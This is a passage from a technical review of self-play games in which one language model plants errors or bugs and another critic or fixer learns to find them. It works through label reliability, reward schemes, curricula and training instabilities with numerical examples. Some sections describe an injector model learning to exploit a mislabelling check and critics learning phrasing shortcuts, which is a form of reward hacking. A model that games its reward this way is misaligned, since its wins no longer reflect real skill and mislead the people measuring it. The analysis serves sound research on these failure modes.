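About three in ten of the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer contain errors, which checks on the final answer would miss. Comparing each step with a reference solution can catch some of these errors, but Juneja and colleagues don't report how often their labels are right. They chose the limits of their closeness filters by validation and report that the results hold up for nearby values, so the exact limits matter little, but the labels could still be wrong.

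Unit tests are the strongest of these checks for code, but they also enforce choices that don't matter. Suppose the baker's program lists the day's orders by time, and a test compares the whole printed list. If the injector sorts the orders by name instead, the test fails and the change counts as a bug, even though either order may suit the shop equally well. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that tests this strict are common. Wei and colleagues warn that human-curated issues and tests can be unreliable without extensive inspection, yet their own game depends on tests that nobody has inspected for this purpose.

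An overly strict test does less harm to a fixer than to a critic. The fixer sees the test or its output, so it can restore the order by time and learn something about following specifications. A critic that sees only the code cannot know which order the test requires, so training it to call the program faulty teaches it to object to a harmless choice.

Stronger checks exist for narrower tasks. Pahwa and colleagues use working attacks, and Poon and Miceli Barone use machine-checked proofs. Both checks need a precise definition of the fault, which is not available for most written work.

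### The repeated-completion rule in numbers

Chen and colleagues accept a changed step as wrong only if the solver succeeds in at least 75% of its attempts from the original step and in none from the changed one. They decided against asking an LLM whether the step is wrong because they expect such a judge to be biased.

They do not give the value of $N$, the number of attempts. It was probably four, because their solvers write four solutions per problem to measure its difficulty, and 75% is three out of four.

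With so few attempts, a harmless change can easily pass. Suppose the injector replaces the baker's second step with "70 ÷ 2 = 35 bags sold". This is true, and a careful solver can still get 13 by subtracting 35 from the 48 bags that 96 rolls would fill. But some solvers will lose track and answer 35. If the change lowers the solver's success to 30%, all four attempts fail with probability

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24.$$

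In about a quarter of cases, then, the rule labels a true step as an error. A real error can also fail the check. Suppose the step becomes "96 − 70 = 36", and the solver notices the slip and corrects it one time in ten. At least one of the four attempts then succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34,$$

and the rule discards the error. More attempts reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

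| Attempts from the changed step | Harmless change (30% success) passes as an error | Real error (10% success) is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4, none may succeed | 24% | 34% |
| 8, none may succeed | 6% | 57% |
| 16, none may succeed | 0.3% | 81% |
| 16, up to two may succeed | 10% | 21% |

The setting in the last row makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the one in the first row, but uses four times as much compute. A rule that allows a few successes makes better use of the extra attempts than one that requires every attempt to fail.

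A rewording that has no effect on the solver rarely passes this test, because the solver must succeed in at least three of four attempts from the original step and then fail all four from the reworded one. The chance of this is at most 2.3%, whatever the solver's true success rate. The greater risk is a step that is true but misleading, which Lightman's labellers could mark as "neutral".

The share of passing steps that are harmless matters for training. With one of the solvers, 21.5% of the first injector's attempts passed. If one attempt in ten had been a true but misleading step like the one above, 2.4% of all attempts would have been harmless changes that passed, or about one in nine of the steps accepted as errors. Nobody knows the real proportion, because Chen and colleagues do not report having people inspect the steps that passed.

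The rule also gets worse at keeping real errors as solvers improve. A reasoning model that rereads its work may recover from a planted error half the time, and the rule would then discard about 94% of such errors. It would keep the errors that this solver can't notice, which are useful for training, but also correct steps that confuse the solver, which are not. With a weaker solver, the rule would keep more ordinary errors, but the solver would also be easier to confuse.

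### Why small label errors grow

A planting model that marks a harmless step as an error always wins against an accurate critic, because the critic accepts the step and the game counts that as a missed error. As the critic improves, the planting model wins less often with real errors but just as often with false ones.

Suppose 1,000 planted steps pass the check and 2% of them, or 20, are in fact harmless. A critic that catches 80% of the 980 real errors misses 196. The injector has 216 wins, of which 20, or 9%, are false. If the critic catches 98%, it misses about 20 real errors, so about half of the injector's wins are false. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the planted steps is mislabelled and the critic catches a share $c$ of the real errors, the false share of the wins is

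$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)(1-c)}.$$

| Real errors caught | Real wins | False wins | False share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 98% | 20 | 20 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The critic in SPC is still near the top of this table. Injector-1 won 13.2% of its games against Critic-1, so a 2% mislabelling rate would make at most 15% of those wins false. False wins would become a serious problem only if the training worked much better or ran much longer.

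Training rewards the injector when a harmless change wins, so it learns to make more of them. In SPC, every attempt earns +1 for a win and −1 otherwise, so only the chance of winning matters. Against a critic that catches 80% of errors, a real error that always passes the check wins 20% of the time. The true but misleading step about 35 bags wins 24% of the time if the critic correctly accepts it. Against a critic that catches 98%, the real error wins only 2% of the time, while the misleading step still wins 24%. As the critic improves, the injector therefore gains more by confusing the solver instead of making mistakes.

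The rewards used by Juneja and colleagues offer some protection against this. Their injector gets 0 for a real error that the critic catches, while the misleading step would earn 0.24 − 0.76, or −0.52, on average if it fooled their check as often as it fooled the repeated completions. A harmless change earns more than 0 on average only if it passes the check more than half the time. But their check compares formulas and values by fixed rules, so it mostly gives the same change the same label. If the injector finds a kind of harmless change that these rules mislabel, it can win nearly every time, and an accurate critic can't stop it.

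When the check marks a harmless step as an error, the critic's rewards change too, because it gets −1 for accepting the step. In SPC, the critic writes four critiques of each planted step. If three accept the harmless step and one invents a fault in it, training penalizes the three accurate critiques and rewards the fourth.

When the injector's harmless steps are mislabelled as errors, the critic is trained to reject them while accepting the solver's untouched correct steps, and the two kinds of step may differ only in style. The critic can therefore learn to recognise the injector's phrasing, the shortcut that Kirchner and colleagues found when the two roles wrote differently.

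Wrong labels have already misled critics, as in BugLab and the game of Miceli Barone and colleagues. They also make progress harder to measure. If 2% of the steps labeled as errors are actually sound, an accurate critic will accept them, so the injector's measured win rate can't fall below 2%. A lower rate means the critic is rejecting some sound steps. A developer might mistake a win rate near zero for success, so the critic also needs a separate test on sound work.

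Bad labels are easier to find because they are concentrated among the wins. In the example, a person can find all 20 harmless steps by reading the 216 steps that beat the 80% critic instead of all 1,000. With the 98% critic, they would read only about 40 steps, half of them mislabelled. An occasional human audit of the wins would therefore take less work as the critic improves, which is also when it is needed most.

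### Labels from the model's own votes

R-Zero shows how labels can get worse over several rounds when no outside check exists. Its question writer, the *challenger*, earns the most when the solver's answers are split. If a share $\hat p$ of the solver's ten answers match the most common one, the reward before a penalty for repetition is

$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|.$$

A question earns a reward of 1 if five of the solver's ten answers agree, but only 0.2 if nine agree. The system then keeps questions with three to seven matching answers and trains the solver to reproduce the most common answer. The solver therefore trains on questions where its vote is least reliable, and a label can be based on only three of the ten answers.

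Huang and colleagues measured the effect on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The last column gives the first-round solver's accuracy on each round's questions.

| Round | Labels that match GPT-4o | Fixed solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |

With 200 questions per round, each label accuracy has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the 16-point drop is too large to be chance. The questions became harder, as intended, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the vote is less reliable on harder questions. GPT-4o probably makes more mistakes on harder questions too, so part of the drop may be measurement error.

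By the third round, about 37% of the labels the solver trained on were wrong. Its average score on mathematics benchmarks still rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 after the third round, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. Huang and colleagues call the decline in label quality a potential bottleneck, but the benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the later fall it caused.

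In an error-planting game, labeling steps by majority vote would do the most harm on the errors the critic most needs to learn to catch. Suppose the critic catches a certain planted error 30% of the time, and the system takes a majority vote of ten of the critic's verdicts. The faulty step would be labeled correct 85% of the time and wrong only 5% of the time, with a tie in the other 10%. Training on these labels would make the critic more confident in the mistakes it already makes. Using several different models to vote would help only if they tended to miss different errors.

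Other systems have tried to stop this decline by adding human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the solver's training, much as Anchored Self-Play mixes in reference bugs. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model labels unlabelled questions from an existing dataset but also trains on a subset with known answers, and its label accuracy rose steadily over three rounds. The human labels are not the only difference from R-Zero, which rewards an opponent for finding questions that split the vote.

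### Essays, research plans and safety arguments

Much of the work that people want critics to examine has no answer key and no tests. There are many good ways to argue a case in an essay, so a difference from a reference essay doesn't prove there is an error. A flaw in a research plan, such as a missing control group, may have no visible effect until someone runs the study. Safety arguments, which explain why a system is safe to use, are even harder to check. A system may be safe for reasons missing from the argument, so a true conclusion doesn't show that the steps are sound. If the conclusion is false, people may find out only through an accident.

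Repeated completions don't help either, because the rule works only if we can tell whether each completed text succeeded. Chen and colleagues plan to extend their game beyond mathematics, but they would first need to replace the answer key in their check. Huang and colleagues say their method can't easily be applied to creative writing and dialogue, because these tasks have no clear criterion of correctness.

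One recent proposal avoids judging the work directly and relies on how each piece was made. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a *judge*, a model that scores answers to open-ended tasks, alongside a challenger that sets the tasks and a solver that answers them. The judge learns from pairs of answers, and the system decides which answer is better without consulting the judge. It uses two kinds of pair:

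- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer that the models assemble from solved subtasks should beat the solver's answer in one attempt, because the subtasks are easier.

Chu and colleagues tested these assumptions by asking another LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, to pick the better answer in each pair. For the first kind of pair, it agreed with the assumed order in 87.9% of cases in the first round, but in about 66% later. They attribute the decline to the harder tasks, which the solver also answers poorly. For the second kind, agreement began at 21.1%, stayed below 50% for three rounds, and later reached 70% to 80%, once the solver could handle the subtasks.

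Chu and colleagues argue that the judge always has a usable signal because one kind of pair is reliable when the other is not. The first round casts doubt on this, because the system makes one pair of each kind for every task it sets aside for the judge, and as a result only about 55% of that round's labels agreed with the outside model, barely better than chance. Leaving out the second kind until the fourth round might work better.

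Training the judge still helped. With a 4-billion-parameter solver, the average score on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds, compared with 16.4 when the judge stayed fixed. The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. But LLMs also score the open-ended benchmarks, so the gains partly reflect those models' preferences. The judge also began as an existing reward model, already trained on judgments of which answers are better.

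The same idea could label planted errors in an essay, since the injector's altered version should be worse than the original. BugLab made a similar assumption when it counted every rewrite as a bug, and that assumption would fail here in the same way. An injector told to weaken an essay might delete a paragraph that the essay is better without. Even when the altered version is worse, the label shows only which version is better, so a critic would learn to rank two texts but not to find the flaw or judge a single text.

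Another option is to plant only errors that a program can check. The injector could misquote a test result in a safety argument, and a program could compare the quote with the original record. It could also put a wrong sample size into a research plan, and a program could recalculate it. The labels would be reliable, but the critic would practise only on errors of this kind. It would not practise finding failure modes that nobody considered, which are often the most dangerous gaps in a safety argument, because a program has no record to check for them.

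People can plant such gaps, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did with bugs in code. An experienced safety engineer could remove a hazard from a finished argument and describe what is missing. The label would then depend on the engineer's judgment, and the engineer would have to be paid for each example, an expense that self-play was meant to avoid.

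## Whether a stronger injector produces a useful curriculum

Even if every planted error is real, training the injector is worthwhile only if it gives the critic a good *curriculum*, a sequence of training examples whose difficulty rises with the learner's skill. Juneja and colleagues argue that a PRM needs such a curriculum because a fixed set of errors can't adapt to a critic that keeps improving. Choi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues also expect self-play to supply one. An injector that never trains costs less and can't drift, so the benefit has to be shown. The argument for it has four premises:

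1. The injector's reward follows the critic's current weaknesses.
2. The critic can learn to catch the errors that the injector finds.
3. What the critic learns from planted errors carries over to real ones.
4. An adapting injector teaches the critic something that more errors from a fixed injector would not.

### Why paying only for wins fails

The simplest way to make an injector target its opponent's weaknesses is to reward it when the opponent fails. If the opponent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the injector's expected reward is $1-p$, which is highest when $p$ is zero. An impossible task therefore gives the injector a higher expected reward than one the opponent could master with a little practice. Two groups that trained agents in simulated worlds found ways around this problem.

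Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split an agent into two players, Alice and Bob. Alice does something, and Bob must either repeat it or undo it. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, Alice earns

$$\gamma\,\max(0,\;t_B-t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If she takes 10 steps and Bob takes 25, she earns $15\gamma$. If she takes 40 and Bob takes 45, she earns only $5\gamma$. Alice does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob. When Bob has to repeat what she did, she has already proved that the task is possible. When he has to undo it, the task is possible only if her actions are reversible, so that version needs a world where they are.

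Planting an error is like setting Bob an undo task. A correct version exists, because the injector started from one, but a fixer may not be able to recover it. For example, an injector can delete a price list in one edit, and a fixer that has never seen the prices can't restore them.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, which adds a second learner. One model designs environments such as mazes, and both learners try to solve them. The designer's reward is the *regret*, the second learner's score minus the first's. If a maze has no way out, both learners score zero, so the designer's reward is also zero. The designer gains most from mazes that the second learner can solve and the first can't yet. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the first learner's strategy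 has the smallest possible worst-case regret. As with the theorems about error-planting games, the proof does not mean that training will reach an equilibrium.

The repair games use a method that takes less compute, rewarding the injector for bugs that the fixer repairs only some of the time. Under GRPO, these are also the only bugs that change the fixer's weights.

With four attempts per bug, the injector of Choi and colleagues earns its full reward for exactly the bugs the fixer can learn from. The reward of Wei and colleagues favours harder bugs, and its expected value peaks at a solve probability of about 0.26. In their game, a bug with solve rate $s$ gives the fixer an average reward of $2s-1$ and the injector $1-1.8s$, as long as some attempts succeed and others fail. When $s$ rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the fixer's average reward rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the injector's falls from 0.55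 to −0.35. Harder bugs therefore raise the injector's reward and lower the fixer's, until the fixer is close to failing every time and the injector's penalty outweighs its gain.

### Three bugs under three rewards

Solve rates don't reveal why a bug is hard. Suppose the fixer sees the baker's program but not its tests, and the injector can plant one of three bugs:

- It deletes the price list, and the prices appear nowhere else. No fixer can restore them.
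- It deletes the line that sorts the day's orders. Nothing else indicates whether the shop sorts them by time or by name, so every fixer has to guess.
- It deletes the rule that adds a bag when an odd roll is left over. The current fixer restores the rule in 25% of attempts, and a stronger one does so in 90%.

The table compares the injector's expected reward under three schemes. The pure-win reward is the probability that the current fixer fails. The intermediate reward is Choi and colleagues' reward with four attempts. Regret is the stronger fixer's solve probability minus the current fixer's.

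| Deleted code | Current fixer | Stronger fixer | Pure win | Intermediate solve rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Sorting line | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Odd-roll rule | 25% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Each reward favours a different bug, and only regret favours the one that teaches a general skill. The difference grows with training. Once the current fixer restores the odd-roll rule in 85% of attempts, the regret for that bug drops to 0.05 and the injector has an incentive to plant other bugs. The fixer can only guess at bugs like the deleted sorting line, and practice doesn't improve its guesses, so the injector keeps receiving 0.85 for them under the intermediate reward.

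With eight attempts, Wei and colleagues' reward is higher for the right bug here, at 0.37 for the odd-roll rule and 0.09 for the sorting line. But that is only because the 25% success rate on the odd-roll rule happens to be close to the reward's target. If the shop could have sorted its orders in four equally plausible ways, a guess would also succeed 25% of the time, and the sorting line would get the same 0.37.

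The two React Redux bugs from *SWE-growth*, the system with a teacher model, show the same limitation with real models. The fixer solved both bugs at the same rate, but the gap between teacher and fixer was −0.25 for the untrained injector's bug and +0.5 for the trained injector's.

Regret also has drawbacks. It needs a second learner, and it gives no credit for a bug that the second learner can't repair yet, even if both learners could eventually do so. It is noisy when there are few attempts. If a designer measured regret as the stronger fixer's best result in four attempts minus the current fixer's average, the sorting line would score about 0.44 instead of 0, because at least one of four guesses is usually right. Regret also doesn't make bugs realistic.

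Most games that train a critic use something close to the pure-win reward. In SPC and APRM, the injector gets +1 only when the critic misses a real error. This reward is less of a problem in mathematics than in repair, because a careful enough reader can in principle find any wrong step. The only tasks an accurate critic cannot win are those where the validity check has mislabelled a harmless step as an error.

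### Weaknesses that the injectors found

SPC's injector learned its opponent's weaknesses. One round of training raised its win rate against Critic-0, the critic it trained against, from 20.6% to 32.5%. But the same injector won only 13.2% of games against Critic-1, which had trained in the meantime. Training the critic on the untrained injector's errors had therefore removed most of the weaknesses that the trained injector exploited in Critic-0. An injector that updates once per round can easily end up trained to beat an outdated critic. APRM's players swap every five updates, which should keep the injector's training more current, though Juneja and colleagues don't report win rates that would confirm this.

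In APRM, fewer than half of the critic's training examples target its current weaknesses, since the rest are untouched correct steps or errors from older injectors. An injector can also exploit only weaknesses that it can trigger and that the validity check can confirm, which may be why APRM's critic kept accepting misused theorems.

The best evidence that targeting difficulty matters little for repair comes from Wei and colleagues, whose models did almost as well when the injector earned the same reward for every valid bug. They point out that real training data contains problems of every difficulty, and that problems that are too easy or too hard waste computation but do no harm. If they are right, a difficulty reward mainly saves compute.

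The errors injectors found were at least partly learnable. SPC's Critic-1 missed far fewer of the trained injector's errors than Critic-0 did, and in Choi and colleagues' experiments, later fixers repaired more of a frozen injector's bugs. But a fixer can't start learning from a bug it never repairs, and in *SWE-growth* the fixer never repaired 47 of the 63 valid bugs.

Choi and colleagues' untrained model repaired 25.8% of BugSourceBench bugs in one attempt and 43.8% at least once in ten attempts. More than half of the bugs would therefore have given it no successful attempt to learn from, even with ten tries. After self-play, these figures were 29.1% and 48.3%, so the fixer could repair some bugs that had been out of its reach. Anchored Self-Play raised the ten-attempt figure to 57.2%.

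### What carried over to real errors

SPC has the clearest evidence of transfer because it tests the critic on human-labeled mistakes that models made while trying to solve problems. The game raised the critic's average on all three benchmarks. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a solution wrongly concludes that two expressions don't match. The critic accepted this conclusion before the game, but after two rounds it pointed out that one expression could be substituted for the other. On DeltaBench, however, the critic caught fewer errors after the game.

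In repair, transfer depended on the kind of bug. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the benchmark's bugs into categories and compared fix rates. "Frozen injector" in the table refers to their fixer-only run.

| Kind of bug | Untrained | Frozen injector | Self-play | Anchored Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 14% | 12% | 16% | 21% |
| Wrong value | 37% | 37% | 37% | 36% |
| Missing edge case | 5% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
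| Misused library function | 20% | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| Other | 33% | 28% | 44% | 38% |

Self-play never did worse than the frozen injector and beat it in four categories. But it repaired slightly fewer misused library functions than the untrained model, and only anchoring improved on that. Library functions often have detailed rules about their inputs, and rewarding an injector only for difficulty doesn't particularly encourage it to plant the mistakes that people and models make with them.

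In *CompassPlay*, rewarding problems for their estimated training value worked better than rewarding difficulty alone, which also suggests that a curriculum based only on difficulty misses some of the possible gains.

### Adaptation or volume

None of this shows that the injector has to adapt. A critic might improve just as much from more errors planted by a fixed injector. To test this, researchers would have to train two critics on equal numbers of fresh errors, one whose injector keeps training and one whose injector is fixed.

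BugLab, the game from 2021, came closest to testing this. When Allamanis and colleagues replaced a fixed set of random bugs with fresh ones throughout training, the share of full repairs rose by 7.0 points on random bugs and 1.2 on real bugs. Training the injector added another 0.2 points on random bugs and 3.0 on real ones, so it accounted for most of the gain on real bugs. But the untrained injector chose its rewrites at random. A language model told to plant subtle errors is a much stronger starting point, so training it may add less.

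The papers on games between language models have no equally clean comparison. For each paper, the table lists the closest comparison and the additional run needed to answer the question.

| Source | Closest comparison | Lead with the trained injector | Missing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | second round against first | 0.9 points on ProcessBench | a second round with more errors from the first injector |
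| Choi and colleagues | self-play against a frozen injector | 1.2 points on BugSourceBench | a frozen injector without reference bugs |
| Wei and colleagues | self-play against repair only | visible only in a chart | fresh bugs from a frozen copy of the model |
| Juneja and colleagues | APRM against a baseline called "Hard Neg." | 3.5 and 7.4 points, for two solvers | the same training with a frozen injector |

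SPC made most of its gain on ProcessBench in the first round. The errors in that round came from an injector that had learned from human-labelled steps but had never played the game, so the round tested a fixed injector.

| Benchmark | Gain from round 1 (untrained injector) | Gain from round 2 (trained injector's errors added) |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | +6.0 | +0.9 |
| PRM800K | +1.8 | +3.0 |
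| DeltaBench | +3.9 | +1.7 |

Part of the first round's 6.0-point gain came from pairing right and wrong critiques of the same step, not from the errors themselves. Without the pairs, the gain would have been 4.2 points, so pairing added twice as much as the whole second round. On PRM800K, the second round gained more than the first. It also added 6,800 critic examples to the first round's 6,400, though, so the number of examples roughly doubled at the same time as the injector changed. More data alone did not guarantee progress, because the version of the second round that paired the two newest players, in which the injector won only 13.2% of games, lowered the critic's score.

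In Anchored Self-Play, the fixer trained with a frozen injector repaired 27.9% of the benchmark's bugs and the one trained by ordinary self-play repaired 29.1%, a difference of about six bugs out of 508. The fixer with the frozen injector also practised on the 900 reference bugs, which ordinary self-play did not use, and made 16 attempts per training prompt instead of four. Choi and colleagues chose 16 so that both runs used similar amounts of computation.

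A fairer comparison uses a run from another part of the paper, in which self-play's fixer also practised on reference bugs. That fixer repaired 29.5% of bugs, 1.6 points more than the one trained with the frozen injector, but the difference is only about eight bugs. On the second base model, the frozen injector did better by 0.7 points, although that figure is hard to trust because of the suspicious match between the two models' results.

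The paper's strongest evidence for adaptation comes from DebugBench, a separate set of 1,340 faulty programs. The untrained model repaired 55.0% of them, the fixer trained with a frozen injector 54.6%, and the self-play fixer 58.7%. The self-play fixer's lead of 4.1 points over the frozen-injector fixer, or about 55 programs, is unlikely to be chance. But when Choi and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of DebugBench, self-play gained only 0.7 points over the untrained model. They report no frozen-injector run for that experiment.

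The full anchored method beat the frozen injector by 8.2 points on BugSourceBench, and both fixers practised on the same reference bugs, so a trained injector can add much more than 1 or 2 points. But this injector had also learned to imitate reference bugs. Choosing the most realistic bugs from a frozen injector's output might have given a similar gain without adapting the injector to the fixer.

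Wei and colleagues compared self-play with a repair-only baseline that used bugs from earlier self-play runs. Those bugs came from an injector that had adapted to a different fixer. The baseline did worse than self-play, which suggests that a stored collection of bugs can't replace new ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the new bugs have to come from an improving injector, because a frozen copy of the model could also have produced new bugs throughout training. Their test of a constant reward for valid bugs doesn't settle this either, because that injector still shared its weights with an improving fixer.

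Juneja and colleagues removed the optimiser designed for games and one of the terms that stabilise training, but they never froze the injector. Their "Hard Neg." baseline may be the missing control, since its name suggests a critic trained on a fixed set of difficult wrong steps, though the paper never describes it. If every problem counts equally, APRM's solvers scored 3.5 points higher than this baseline with GPT-OSS-120B and 7.4 points higher with Gemma-3-27B.

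Another baseline, ARM, trains its generator in a separate stage before the final critic, and it did much worse than APRM. With Gemma-3-27B it scored about 65%, while the same solver reached 80% using tree of thoughts without a trained critic. Because ARM did so much worse than prompting alone, APRM's lead over it is little evidence that adaptation helps.

SPC lacks a control that would take little work to run. Critic-0 could be trained on the second round's examples alone, and its score compared with the first round's 76.8%. Almost nothing except the injector would differ, because Chen and colleagues had Critic-0 write the critiques in both rounds and the two sets of examples are nearly the same size. The published training data would be enough for this test if each example is labeled with its round.

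## Loss of balance, cycling and collapse in training

In an error-planting game, unlike in ordinary training with fixed examples, each player's examples come from an opponent that is also changing. An injector that adapts can therefore make training worse as well as better. The table lists five ways training can get worse and a measurement that reveals each one.

| Failure | What happens | How to detect it |
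|---|---|---|
| One player nearly always wins | The loser has no successes to learn from and the winner has no failures | Win rates or solve rates pile up near 0 or 1 |
| Cycling with forgetting | The players chase each other's latest strategy | The newest critic misses more of an old injector's errors than an earlier critic did |
| Mode collapse | The injector plants only a few kinds of error | The variety in a sample of planted errors falls |
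| Distribution drift | Planted errors become less like real ones | The score on a fixed set of real errors falls while the score on planted errors rises |
| One-sided critic | The critic flags almost everything or almost nothing | Of the share of errors caught and the share of sound steps accepted, one is very high and the other very low |

### Why the win rate is not enough

The injector's win rate doesn't distinguish these failures. A win rate near zero may mean that the critic is excellent, that it is rejecting every step, or that the injector is repeating errors the critic has seen many times. A win rate near one half doesn't rule out failure either, because it can occur when the two models cycle through the same strategies without improving.

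An average can also hide a loss of balance. If a fixer always repairs half of the bugs and never repairs the other half, its average solve rate is 50%, but it learns nothing from any of them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a real case in which one model wrote problems and another solved them. A training objective called CISPO rapidly lowered the solver's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its outputs are, until it did nearly the same thing on every attempt at a problem. The solve rates for individual problems then clustered at 0% and 100%. Problems with those solve rates brought the problem-writer no reward, so it had nothing to learn from. With a variant of the older REINFORCE algorithm, the solver's entropy stayed stable.

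The repair games reward their injectors in a similar way, so the same thing could happen there. Suppose the fixer of Choi and colleagues came to repair half of the bugs in 98% of attempts and the other half in 2%. Its four attempts at a bug would then all succeed or all fail about 92% of the time. In about 72% of tasks, this would be true of all four planted bugs, so each would earn −0.2 and the injector would learn nothing about difficulty from that task. A developer therefore needs to look at the whole distribution of solve rates as well as the average.

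Chen and colleagues report one-sided results for other critics. When they prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to act as a critic on PRM800K, it caught 85.2% of wrong steps but accepted only 18.6% of right ones, for an average of 51.9%. On DeltaBench, a PRM called Math-Shepherd caught 98.8% of errors and accepted 7.7% of sound steps, while the PRM trained on PRM800K caught 26.8% and accepted 90.1%. The two PRMs average 53.3% and 58.5%, which suggests only that they are weak. Their harmonic means, 14.3% and 41.3%, reflect the imbalance because a harmonic mean is low whenever either rate is low. These critics were not trained by self-play, but a self-play game can produce the same fault if its equilibrium lets a critic reject everything.

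To measure mode collapse, a developer can sort a sample of planted errors by type and calculate the entropy $H$ of the shares. The effective number of types is $e^H$. An injector that uses SPC's five types of error equally often scores 5, while one that plants calculation errors 90% of the time and each of the other types 2.5% of the time scores about 1.6. The score depends on how the developer sorts the errors. For example, the one-line edits that Wei and colleagues got from plain prompting could fall into several categories and still be the same shallow kind of bug.

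### Cycling in numbers

Suppose an injector can plant only two types of error, arithmetic slips and misread conditions, and the critic divides a fixed amount of attention between them. The injector plants a slip with probability $\tfrac12 + x$, and the critic gives slips a share $\tfrac12 + y$ of its attention. If the critic catches each type with a probability equal to its share of attention, the miss rate is

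$$\left(\tfrac12+x\right)\left(\tfrac12-y\right)+\left(\tfrac12-x\right)\left(\tfrac12+y\right)=\tfrac12-2xy.$$

The equilibrium is an even split by both players, where $x=y=0$. The injector's training raises the miss rate and the critic's lowers it. If both players take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment, the new values are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.2\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.2\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two equations gives $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=1.04\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$. Each step therefore multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.04}$, or about 1.02. The table shows how they move, starting from $x=0.1$ and $y=0$.

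| Step | Slips among planted errors | Critic's attention to slips | Critic's miss rate against the step 0 injector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 50% | 62% | 47.7% |
| 16 | 36% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 24 | 50% | 34% | 53.2% |
| 32 | 69% | 51% | 49.9% |

The injector starts with too many slips, so the critic pays more attention to them. The injector then turns to misread conditions, the critic follows, and the injector goes back to slips. Each full cycle takes about 32 steps and leaves both players further from the even split. After about 82 steps, the distance has grown from 0.1 to 0.5, the maximum for either share. Four steps later, the critic ignores slips completely.

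The last column shows the forgetting: the critic at step 24 does worse against the original injector than the critic at step 8, despite three times as much training. The players' win rates against each other barely show this, since the miss rate stays within about three points of 50% throughout the first circuit.

If the players take turns instead of moving together, they circle the even split indefinitely without getting closer or further away. The cycle also depends on the assumption that the critic has a fixed amount of attention. If it could get better at catching slips without getting worse at catching misread conditions, nothing would drive the cycle. SPC's game ran for only two rounds, so it can't show whether real critics cycle in this way.

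### Optimistic updates

The optimiser that Juneja and colleagues use in APRM is meant to stop this kind of cycling. If $z$ stands for both players' settings and $F(z)$ for the gradients that they follow downhill, its update with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\big(2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\big).$$

Each player doubles its current gradient and subtracts the previous one. This is the same as taking the current gradient and adding its latest change, so the step allows for where the opponent is heading. Researchers call such updates *optimistic*. In the example they become

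$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.4\,y_t+0.2\,y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.4\,x_t-0.2\,x_{t-1}.$$

After the first few steps, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 2% a step, halving about every 33 steps. The step size is unchanged, so the different outcome comes only from using the previous gradient.

Juneja and colleagues trace this method to research on *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces artificial examples, such as images, and another learns to tell them from real ones. Ordinary gradient methods can cycle, behave chaotically or diverge in games like this, and researchers developed optimistic updates as a remedy. The term "mode collapse" also comes from GAN research, where it describes a generator that produces only a few kinds of image.

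### What APRM's theorems guarantee

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium. They also state a theorem that optimistic updates converge to it at a linear rate, so the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor at every step. That factor can be very close to 1, so convergence can still be slow.

Both theorems are about policies, the probabilities that each player gives to its possible outputs. The theory assumes that an update can change these probabilities directly, but a training update changes billions of network weights, each of which affects the probabilities of many outputs. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the existence of an equilibrium doesn't mean that gradient training will find it, and that they don't claim to find it. Their introduction nevertheless presents the training as provably convergent.

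The theorem also assumes that both players update at once with exact gradients, while APRM freezes one player for five updates at a time and estimates gradients from small batches. Even exact convergence wouldn't guarantee a good critic, because the equilibrium could be uninformative.

The proof itself has a gap. APRM subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\tau$, when a player moves away from its starting policy, and adds a bonus for entropy. These two terms make each player's payoff curve downwards in its own policy. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the game must then have a single equilibrium that draws both players towards it, but this doesn't follow. For example, suppose two players choose numbers $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, and earn $ab-0.005a^2$ and $ab-0.005b^2$ respectively. Each payoff curves downwards in the player's own number, but there is one equilibrium where both choose 1 and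 another where both choose −1, and which one they reach depends on where they start.

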